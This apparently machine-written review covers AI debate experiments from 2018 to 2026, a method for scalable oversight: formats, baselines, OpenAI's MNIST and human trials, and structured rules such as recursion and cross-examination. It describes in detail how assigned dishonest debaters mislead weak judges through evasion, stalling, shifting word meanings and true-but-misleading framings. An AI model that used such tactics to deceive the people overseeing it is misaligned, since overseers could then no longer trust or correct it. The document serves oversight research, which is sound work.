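# Structured and free-text formats in AI debate experiments, 2018 to 2026

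## What a debate experiment measures and what can vary in its format

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two debaters, which may be people or AI systems, argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debate experiment tests part of that hope on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

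Debate addresses a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods developers use to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. People rate the model's outputs, and the model learns to produce outputs that get high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training produces a model that only sounds truthful. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science cannot give useful feedback on it.

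Researchers cannot score a judge on questions that nobody can check, so they substitute questions that experts can answer and the judge cannot. They then measure how close the debate brings the judge to the experts' level. This method is called sandwiching.

### The basic design

Each debate starts from one question and two candidate answers, one of them correct. The honest debater argues for the correct answer and the dishonest debater for the wrong one. These names describe the side each debater defends, and in most experiments the researchers assign the sides. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Random guessing gives 50%.

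Some experiments record more than the judge's verdict. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where both debaters and judges were human, the judge stated a probability for each answer after every round and chose when to stop. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with even odds scores −1, and one who continues twice and reaches 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25. The penalty for continuing discourages long debates, because with unlimited rounds the debaters could eventually reveal the whole source text and the judge would no longer need them.

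### The choices behind the two labels

The labels "structured" and "free-text" each cover several decisions about a debate's format, and a team can make most of those decisions separately.

| Format choice | Options | What it may change for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a move | Numbered claims and objections, or ordinary prose | How easily the judge notices a point that nobody has answered |
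| What the judge decides | One narrow claim, or the whole transcript | Whether the judge checks a single point or weighs everything |
| Commitment to earlier statements | Cross-examination, or no formal device | How freely a debater can change what a word meant |
| Checkable evidence | None, verified quotes, or a source the judge can read | How much the judge has to take on trust |
| Judge's questions | Comments after each round, or silence until the verdict | Whether the judge can steer the debate towards a doubt |
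| Turn order and length | Simultaneous or sequential turns; number of rounds; word limits | Who gets the last word, and how much there is to read |

In debate experiments, recursion means making one disputed claim the subject of the next round, so the debate narrows until the judge has only a small point to decide. Cross-examination means questioning a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later debate. A verified quote is a passage that software has confirmed appears word for word in the source.

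A structured format fixes the form of the debaters' moves, usually as numbered claims, objections and a choice of which claim to pursue. In a free-text format, the debaters write prose and the judge weighs the whole transcript. The same evidence rules, judge's questions and turn order can be used with either format. Free-text formats can still restrict what debaters write. Michael and colleagues let debaters write whatever prose they liked, but limited each turn to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotation.

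Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) note in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that the 2018 proposal was stricter than their own format, because its judge had to decide only one component to settle the whole debate, whereas their judges read everything. This is arguably the most fundamental difference in the table, since it changes the judge's job as well as the layout of the text.

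### One dispute in both formats

In an invented story, Marta sells tickets at a railway station. Her brother Tomas asks for a ticket to Orvell, and she sells him one to Kesh. The question for a judge who has not read the story is why she does this. The correct answer is that she does it on purpose, because men who want to harm him are waiting in Orvell, and the wrong answer is that she makes a mistake.

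In a structured debate the honest debater might state its answer and support it with three claims:

1. Before Tomas arrives, Marta learns that two men are waiting for him in Orvell.
2. She checks the ticket before she hands it over.
3. A clerk who knows of the danger and checks the ticket does not sell the wrong one by accident.

The dishonest debater states its own answer, with claims about Marta's sixteen-hour shift, and then turns to its opponent's list. It does not contest claim 1, which the rules may count as agreement, but it objects to claim 2: Marta looks at the ticket but does not read it. If the debate recurses on that objection, the next round concerns only whether Marta read the name on the ticket, and the long shift is relevant only if it bears on that question. Both sides offer new, smaller claims, and the judge settles the debate by deciding whether she read the name.

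The dishonest debater could still change its story between rounds, saying in one that Marta never read the name and in another that she read it and confused the two towns. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later rounds whether Marta read the name. If the copy's answer conflicts with the opponent's, the judge sees both.

In a free-text debate, the honest debater writes a paragraph. It tells the judge that the porter warned Marta that "two fellows in Orvell are asking for your brother", and that she then "read the name twice and slid the ticket under the glass". The debater adds that people who read a name twice rarely get it wrong. The dishonest debater replies at the same length that Marta had spent "sixteen hours on the stool", that she had given another passenger the wrong ticket that morning, and that the porter is a gossip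 whom nobody believes. Software marks the quotations as genuine. No quotation supports the claim about the porter, so the judge has to decide whether to trust it.

The dishonest debater has also said nothing about Marta reading the name twice. Under the structured rules, that silence could have counted as agreement. In free text, the honest debater has to use some of its words to point out the silence, or the judge has to notice it without help.

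The two versions also differ in their quotations, though. The prose version relied heavily on them, and a team could add them to the numbered claims without changing anything else. If judges did better with the prose, the quotations alone might explain why.

### Information gaps and capability gaps

How researchers keep the judge ignorant matters as much as the format. One way is an information gap, in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters and let the debaters reveal at most about 1.8% of a story per round. General knowledge hardly helped because the stories were fiction, so in 91% of debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

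In a capability gap, the debaters and the judge see the same material, but the debaters reason better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines this formally by giving each participant a capability κ, where a higher κ means higher accuracy when answering alone. The weak condition requires the judge's κ to be lower than that of the more capable of the two experts, and the strong condition requires it to be lower than both. In practice, teams estimate the gap from test scores. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, with human non-experts and weaker models as judges. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well.

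Debaters can also have tools that the judge lacks. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge.

The two main gaps differ in how much the judge depends on the debaters. A judge who cannot see the story has to rely on them, while one who can see the whole problem may work out an answer alone and ignore the debate. Khan and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring hidden texts.

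### Baselines

Judge accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the judge's accuracy when given the question and the two answers without a debate. In experiments that hide a text from the judge, researchers can also measure the judge's accuracy with the full text, which is roughly the best a debate could achieve.

Another option is to record what the same judges believe before the debate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. The researchers had balanced the judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Neither group started at the 50% expected from guessing.

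Consultancy is the other common baseline. One expert, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers, with no opponent, and the judge can ask questions. The consultant has the wrong answer half the time, so accuracy is the average of two figures:

consultancy accuracy = ½ × (accuracy with a correct consultant + accuracy with an incorrect consultant)

A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% when the consultant argues for the correct answer and 0% when the consultant argues for a wrong one, which averages to 50%. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates an expert that may be lying. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round of consultancy could contain as much argument and quotation as a round of debate.

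Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues criticize both baselines. They object that a judge alone sees less information than a judge with a debate, and that beating consultancy mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time. They also doubt that judge accuracy is a good measure for comparing methods. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick its own answers to questions from a set of school mathematics problems, it chose correctly more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be highly accurate without providing any supervision.

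Their alternative measures how much better an agent does by telling the truth. It is log(p₁) − log(p₂), where p₁ is the probability the judge assigns to the agent's answer when the agent argues for the true answer, and p₂ is the corresponding probability when it argues for the false one. If those are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For simultaneous debate between identical debaters, this is equivalent to scoring the judge, so the objection applies much more to comparisons between debate and consultancy than to comparisons between two debate formats.

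Accuracy can also mislead when correct and incorrect answers are not balanced. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had judges mark a model's solutions as right or wrong. One of the models solves about 74% of the programming problems alone, so a judge who approved everything it wrote would be right about 74% of the time. The study instead used macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, with equal weight for each.

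### Why accuracies from different studies do not line up

Judges reached 84% accuracy in Michael and colleagues' experiment, which used human debaters and a hidden story. Carro and colleagues report 57.6%, about 26 points lower. In both experiments the debaters wrote prose and the judges weighed the whole transcript, but the experiments differed in their questions, debaters and judges, and in the gap between debaters and judges. Even if one study had used numbered claims, it would have been wrong to attribute the difference in accuracy to the format.

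Subtracting each study's baseline does not fix this. When the text is hidden from the judge, any useful passage a debater quotes raises accuracy, even if the arguments add nothing, but when the judge already sees everything, a gain has to come from better checking of the material. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran one debate format on both kinds of task. Where the article was hidden, debate led to higher accuracy than the judge alone, except with the weakest judge model. Results on the other tasks were mixed. Elasky and colleagues did not try to fully reconcile their findings with earlier ones, because the protocols, tasks and judges differ too much.

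### What a clean test of format would hold fixed

A clean test changes one row of the table and keeps the rest the same. The questions, pairs of answers, debaters, judges and everyone's access to the source must be the same in each condition. The amount of text matters too. Khan and colleagues found that judge models favour longer arguments, so they capped every transcript at 900 words. In each of three rounds, two debaters had up to 150 words each, or a single consultant had up to 300. They also had the judge models assess each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped, because these judges tended to favour an answer for its position.

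Several experiments have varied one feature of the format at a time. Khan and colleagues compared quotations alone, arguments alone and both together, using the same debater and judge models. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so the evidence rule affects accuracy on its own. Kenton and colleagues cut the number of rounds from three to one and, separately, switched between simultaneous and sequential turns. Neither change made a significant difference. Carro and colleagues nevertheless chose simultaneous turns, citing earlier evidence that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

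Experiments also need to control for style, because a new format can change how debaters write. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) rewrote only one side's arguments and rebuttals in debates about detective stories, for example by adding jargon or making them longer. Among 369 participants, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The team had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style probably matter less. Still, a style effect of that size could be mistaken for an effect of format.

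Researchers comparing numbered claims with prose cannot reuse transcripts as easily, because the debaters have to argue again from the start. The debaters would also need comparable practice in both formats, or the test would partly measure familiarity. Conditions can also change during a study. Michael and colleagues added consultancy months after they began collecting debates, and the set of debaters changed in the meantime, so they ran partial controls for this.

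Such a test also needs roughly 250 independent debates per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 74% and 84% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. Even with only two options for each row of the table, there are 64 possible formats, so no team is likely to test them all. A team could more realistically start from one format, change one row at a time, and test a few combinations of rules that seem likely to depend on each other, such as recursion and cross-examination.

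## The 2018 proposal and the first free-text trials at OpenAI

In 2018, Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a game between two AI systems. Each system states an answer to a question, and the two answers may be the same. The systems then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each debater only for winning. Developers need the debates only during training. Afterwards, they can ask the system a question and use its opening answer.

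Both debaters in this game choose what to argue for, whereas in most later experiments one has to defend a wrong answer. The team hoped that training would push both towards the truth, because a debater with a false answer would keep losing to an opponent who exposed it.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) uses the question of where to go on vacation as its main example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. If both debaters are strong, the judge can ignore points neither of them mentioned, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers, because Alice would have raised a better objection if she had one. One line of argument then stands in for all the arguments they could have had. Similarly,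 an amateur watching two professionals play Go cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

For a debate to narrow in this way, the judge must be strict and rule against a debater who switches arguments. If Alice had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii, Bob should have won, since Bali had already beaten her first answer. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues suspected that people might find this unintuitive, because a judge who has seen one point exposed as misleading may still believe a more emotionally convincing one that nobody attacked. They proposed instructing the judge to address this, and the game had no other way to keep debaters to the point.

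### Why a weak judge might be enough

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve, gives some support to the hope that a short debate can settle a hard question. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists usually use polynomial time as a formal approximation of what is feasible to compute in practice.

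Working alone, such a judge can answer only the questions in a class called P. If an AI system supplies evidence for the judge to check, the judge can settle the questions in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check, as with a large sudoku. A second system that attacks the evidence extends the range further, and so does each additional reply. If H is the judge, q is the question and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the statements, the first debater can force a win when

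∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The question is whether the first debater can make an opening statement, and then answer whatever the opponent replies at each turn, so that the judge approves at the end. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, questions of this form make up PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any PSPACE question if both debaters play optimally.

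Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice then has to split that half the same way.

| Range in dispute | Actual number of primes | Alice's claim | Her claims for the two halves |
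|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge has had to check only a few additions and one number. Each split halves the range, so about 20 splits are enough for a million numbers.

Bob can always find the false half because the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Prime counting is also unusually well suited to narrowing, since every claim has one exact meaning and the halves combine by addition. The team acknowledged that many real judgments combine several lines of evidence in more complicated ways, and that it was unclear whether focusing on one of them would give the right answer in general.

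### Debating one pixel at a time

The paper's only experiment with machine players used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The team trained a judge, a small neural network, to recognize a digit from a few non-black pixels picked at random. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The team did not train the judge any further during the debates.

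In each debate the two players saw the whole image. The honest player named the correct digit and the liar named a wrong one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had six, or four in the other version. The judge then scored the two named digits, and the player whose digit scored higher won. Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, but the honest player still had to beat every wrong answer, because the team played a separate debate for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of those lies succeeded.

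A search program played both sides, trying 10,000 continuations before each move and using the judge to evaluate them. The results therefore show what happens when debaters play very well and can predict the judge's reactions exactly.

The team also ran a version where the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The last two columns below give the share of images on which the honest player won, averaged over which player went first.

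| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate without a commitment | Debate with a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues said the overall gain arose because an image is more likely to contain pixels that are convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. But much of the gain came from a format rule that made the liar commit to a digit, which added 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. Without the commitment, the liar could start with pixels that fitted several digits and settle on whichever one the honest player's moves had not ruled out.

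Commitment also made turn order matter less. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest player did 14 points better moving second than moving first. With commitment, the difference was 3 points.

Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules did not let players reveal black pixels. An honest player therefore could not show the judge a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

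The experiment is much less informative about debates in prose. A revealed pixel was always genuine and had only one meaning. Players could not dodge a question or pretend to have misunderstood it, and the judge received all six pixels at once, so it could not lose track of an objection. The game also did not test narrowing a dispute to one final point, because the judge weighed all the pixels together. In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that natural language was the most important domain for debate and that the team had started with images because they were easier.

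### People in place of AI debaters

The team moved towards natural-language debate with a website where people could debate whether a picture hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Debaters could say anything and draw rectangles on the picture, but the judge saw the rectangles only as outlines on a blank background. Each debater could reveal one pixel per debate, and only those pixels were guaranteed to be true.

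Revealing a single pixel is more useful than it seems, because a debater who hears a false claim about a pixel's color can reveal that pixel and win. Leaving it hidden therefore amounts to accepting the claim. In the team's example, Alice says a small rectangle is centered on the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, says the picture shows a dog on a lawn and the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel for which Bob has no plausible explanation, and Alice reveals it.

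When OpenAI staff informally played this debate game about a picture, the honest debater usually won. Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that this may be due more to human limits than to debate itself. A judge could ask both players to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, and a person inventing a picture cannot keep up with one who is looking at it, though an AI debater might.

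Language models of the time could not sustain a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in all three roles, in experiments designed with social scientists. They wanted questions with known answers, plausible wrong answers and at least some facts the judge could check. The full argument for the correct answer also had to be too long to fit into the debate, since otherwise the honest debater could write it out. The debaters needed practice at lying, because an honest debater might beat a novice liar but lose to an expert one. Irving and Askell thought that if one debate structure was reliably better than another, that result might carry over to future AI systems more easily than any absolute level of accuracy. They also announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists for it.

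The OpenAI team had already tried a few debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one of the first, the lay judge hardly interacted with the debaters, because the team wanted to keep tone of voice and facial expressions from giving the liar away. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never found out about the mistake, so could not correct it.

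In a later debate about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problems, the judge could comment and ask questions throughout. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and anything else they said could be a lie. The liar claimed to have a fast algorithm. The honest debater pressed for details, quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one, and showed that the liar's algorithm broke this rule. The judge and the several people who later read the transcript all identified the honest debater.

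Irving and Askell concluded that "the structure of the debate matters a great deal". That is plausible, but the second debate had a different question as well as a more active judge, and they did not intend its transcript as real data. The transcript does show that an argument in ordinary prose can narrow to a checkable contradiction, at least when the judge cooperates and the text is no longer than 3,000 words.

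### The free-text trials of 2019

A team at OpenAI that included Irving began testing debate with people more systematically in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that they first planned to have two debaters alternate free-text statements of up to 350 characters, or about 60 words. The researchers would show the transcripts to many judges on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was judges' accuracy before they saw any information, and the harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which could argue for either the correct or the incorrect answer. The harder baseline resembles the consultancy baseline of later studies, except that the judge read one explanation and asked no questions.

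The team soon had doubts about its judges, who were Mechanical Turk workers. Even workers screened for ability tried to finish as fast as possible, and they could not talk to the debaters. The team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. This is probably the most important observation from the trials, because it makes careless judging an unlikely explanation for the failures.

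It also changed what the team was trying to measure. Barnes and colleagues set a target for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. They chose this target because beating a baseline by a few points would not show that honest debaters had the systematic advantage the theory predicted. They also wanted the people involved to feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage.

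When the target for judge accuracy is high, a small team can reject a bad format within days. If judges were right 90% of the time, three or more wrong verdicts in ten independent debates would occur only about 7% of the time. Confirming a good format takes longer. Even if every verdict were correct, it would take 29 debates to rule out an accuracy of 90% or less at the usual 5% significance level.

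Barnes still preferred this standard in 2025. In a discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she argued for well-trained judges who engage deeply and for very high reliability. She wrote that studies testing for a statistically significant margin over a baseline need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. The standard affects which formats count as successful. For example, the 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues reported for human debates in prose would have missed OpenAI's target.

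### Physics questions

The team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. The judge sees the whole problem, so such questions create a capability gap between the debaters and the judge rather than an information gap.

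Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no simple, decisive argument for the correct answer. The debaters also had to understand why the answer was correct. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos showed clearly how the springs behaved, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could find a good explanation. Other questions turned out to be ambiguous when someone tried to write the dishonest argument and found it quite reasonable.

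The team also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge saw only in limited quotes. It set these aside in favor of physics questions, partly because physics involved concepts unfamiliar to the judge, and debate would have to handle such concepts to supervise very capable systems. Researchers at NYU returned to hidden texts in 2022.

Barnes and colleagues published no table of judge accuracy for the free-text debates. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. People played the AI systems and tried to win, and the team adjusted the rules in response. The team was also looking for the easiest questions on which debate should work but did not. Its observations are good evidence that free-text debate can fail with capable judges, but they cannot show how often it fails on ordinary questions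 or how much a different format would improve accuracy.

### How the free-text debates failed

The most common complaint was evasion. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or called them too vague to answer. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to know what "varying" meant, then asked the honest debater a new question.

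These moves often let the dishonest debater control the narrative and steer the debate away from the weak parts of the argument. Many debates did not narrow. Each side repeated slightly different versions of its most compelling point, and judges struggled to track which objections the other side had answered. Under the 2018 rules, a debater who abandons an argument should lose, but a judge can apply that rule only after noticing that the debater has abandoned one.

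In a subtler failure, the dishonest debater would choose the wrong framework for the whole question and then make claims that were individually true. With the ice cube, the debater might argue that the water level falls because ice takes up more room than the water it melts into, and because the air in the part of the bubble below the waterline escapes when the ice melts. Both premises are true, so the honest debater cannot refute the argument by disputing either one. The argument fails because it leaves out the ice above the waterline, which also melts and runs into the glass. Barnes and colleagues found that debates went worse when the honest debater could only attack the other side's framework than when the honest debater was building an argument. They also worried that speaking first or last might give one side an advantage.

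Prose accounts for only some of these problems. Numbering objections would make unanswered ones easier to spot, but a debater can present a misleading framework just as well in numbered claims. To counter such frameworks, the team wanted both debaters to move at the same time, each presenting a case and attacking the other's, which they could do in free text. The 350-character limit may also have contributed, since an honest debater who has to repeat an ignored question has little room left to explain why it matters. The team did not test these possibilities separately.

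Filan asked Barnes whether a more careful reader could have overcome the difficulties, but Barnes thought the problem was more fundamental. When two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson cannot tell which accusation to pursue, however closely they read. The physicists do know, but in free text the one who is wrong can steer the debate away from the mistake. The team next tried to prevent this with rules that used explicit claims, recursion and cross-examination.

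## Explicit claims, recursion and cross-examination, 2019

The OpenAI team developed its structured format by changing the rules each time a dishonest debater found a new way to win. Barnes and colleagues published the resulting rules and the reasons for them. Most of the rules were meant to prevent the evasion and drift that had spoiled the free-text debates. Cross-examination was meant to stop debaters from changing what they meant, a problem that became worse once the team introduced recursion.

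### The rules of a round

In every round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round goes through five stages.

| Stage | Rule | Free-text failure behind the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Both debaters write at the same time. Each gives two to four supporting claims, in at most 250 characters including the position they support | One debater set a misleading framework, and the other could only attack it |
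| Objections | Both debaters then object at the same time, again in at most 250 characters. They can attack a single claim or the way the claims fit together | Judges lost track of which objections the other side had answered |
| Replies | Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their argument | Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended to misunderstand them |
| Recursion | One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round | Both sides repeated their most compelling points, and the debate did not narrow |
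| Verdict | The debate stops when no challenged objection remains or when it reaches a limit on rounds. The winner of the last round wins the debate | Judges had to weigh two long arguments about unfamiliar physics |

The reply stage does the most to prevent evasion. A debater must either concede an objection and accept it as part of their own argument, or challenge it and possibly stake the whole debate on it. Neither option lets them stall by asking what a word means, as the dishonest debater did in the debate about floating ice.

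The team had no settled way to choose among several challenged objections, so it made the test deliberately harsh by letting the dishonest debater choose. A dishonest debater would probably avoid objections to their own false claims and choose an objection to one of the honest debater's claims. The honest debater could then win only if every claim they had written, however minor, could survive a round of its own.

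The judge could read the earlier rounds for context but was supposed to decide only the last one. The team told judges that exactly one debater was trying to be truthful and helpful. A judge who believes this can look for evidence of a lie, which may be much easier than weighing two whole arguments, and can accept anything both debaters agree on.

In real training, both debaters might lie. Barnes and colleagues argued that honesty would still be the best strategy if it beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They were less sure that training would find this strategy, because a judge who reliably rewards only complete honesty gives a dishonest model little reason to become slightly more honest.

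### Nine primes or eight

The team illustrated the rules with the easily checked question of how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The honest debater correctly answers eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), while the dishonest debater answers nine.

To support that answer, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four, the dishonest debater challenges the objection, and the debate recurses on it. The next round is therefore only about whether there are four or five primes up to 10.

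The dishonest debater now has to find five primes where there are only four. It claims that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first claim is true, since 2, 3 and 5 are prime. The only prime above 5 in the upper range is 7, so the second claim is true only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, which means the debater has counted 5 twice.

The dishonest debater can answer either objection because the word "between" is ambiguous. If the honest debater says that only one prime is between 5 and 10, the dishonest debater can reply that the range includes 5. If the honest debater says that the two counts cannot simply be added because the ranges overlap, the dishonest debater can reply that the upper range starts after 5. Each reply sounds reasonable to a judge who sees only that part of the debate.

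Under the cross-examination rule, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means before choosing an objection. The dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The upper range then contains only one prime, so the honest debater objects to the claim that it contains two and quotes the answer. The judge has to check only the numbers 6 to 10. If the dishonest debater had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead.

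### How recursion made ambiguity worse

The honest debater could have settled the prime-number dispute by openly asking for a definition. The physics debates were harder because a debater could seldom define an unfamiliar concept for the judge in 250 characters. Recursion made this harder still by separating a claim from the argument around it. When the debaters argued about a phrase in one round, the judge might not remember what it had to mean in another.

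The problem arose in a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge.

Before the air escapes, the ice and air below the waterline together push aside a weight of water equal to the iceberg's weight. Afterwards, water fills the hole and the iceberg sinks until the ice alone pushes aside the same amount, so the water level doesn't change.

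The dishonest argument depends on using both meanings of "the iceberg's displacement":

- If the phrase means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but no water has to spill.
- If the phrase means the ice and the air together, an increase would make water spill, but there is no increase.

The dishonest debater could change what it meant by "displacement" to suit the attack, saying that it meant the ice when its opponent disputed that displacement increases, and the ice and the air when its opponent disputed the step from displacement to spilling. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under challenge.

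The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably. An example they drafted takes up about 220 of the 250 characters allowed. The judge could not simply rule against whoever was ambiguous either, because honest debaters wrote ambiguous sentences too.

The phrase also had more than two meanings. "Displacement" could refer to the volume of ice below the waterline or to the water that the whole weight of the ice pushes aside, and it could also include displaced air. The honest debater can ask which of two meanings the opponent intends, but if there are more meanings than the debate has room to rule out, the opponent always has a convenient one left.

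Longer turns might have helped, since a limit of 250 characters leaves little room for definitions. Barnes and colleagues did not report testing recursion with a higher limit, so their observations do not separate the effects of recursion and short turns. They expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement, and a few hundred extra characters would probably not be enough for those.

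### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes told Filan that she first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless because an opponent can choose from a huge number of questions and will look for one the list does not cover. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested asking a version of the debater that did not know what came later.

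Cross-examination is straightforward with AI debaters. The software saves a copy of a debater as soon as the debater finishes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The question and the answer are each limited to 200 characters. The copy has seen everything up to its own statement, but not the opponent's later objections or the point on which the debate recursed. The opponent can ask a question about ten times and show the judge the most useful exchange. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the parts of it that a debater quotes.

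The copy of the dishonest debater therefore has to explain "the iceberg's displacement" without knowing which meaning will be convenient. It has three options:

- **It says that it meant the ice alone.** The honest debater accepts that the ice's displacement increases and attacks the conclusion that water spills.
- **It says that it meant the ice and the air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks and displaces more, since the air escapes and does not sink.
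- **It gives different answers on different occasions.** The honest debater quotes two that conflict.

Repeated questions make it hard to hide an inconsistency. If each copy independently chooses between the two meanings at random, the chance that all ten copies agree is about 0.2%. If copies choose one meaning 90% of the time, ten questions still have about a 65% chance of producing both answers.

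The same arithmetic can hurt an honest debater who answers carelessly. If an honest copy makes a slip in 5% of its answers, ten questions have a 40% chance of producing at least one slip, which the dishonest debater can quote. The judge would then need to tell a slip from a deliberate change of meaning. A reader pointed out in a comment on Barnes and colleagues' post that obscure questions make this harder, because even honest people may answer them differently at different times.

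A dishonest copy could also refuse to say definitely whether a claim is true. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would hurt the dishonest debater's case, because the honest debater could quote the refusal as soon as the opponent relied on that claim. They still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency was the most likely way to break the rule. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) suggested also giving debaters tools to inspect the internal workings of an opponent's earlier copies, which might reveal an intention that the copy would not admit to.

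Cross-examination works best if the honest debater can predict how the copy will answer. Otherwise the honest debater may object to the wrong part of the argument before learning which meaning the copy will defend. The team planned to use two copies of one model as the debaters, and Barnes told Filan that the debaters would also share activations, the internal signals a model produces as it works. Neither debater would then have private plans. This assumption does not hold for two people or two unrelated models.

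### From PSPACE to NEXP

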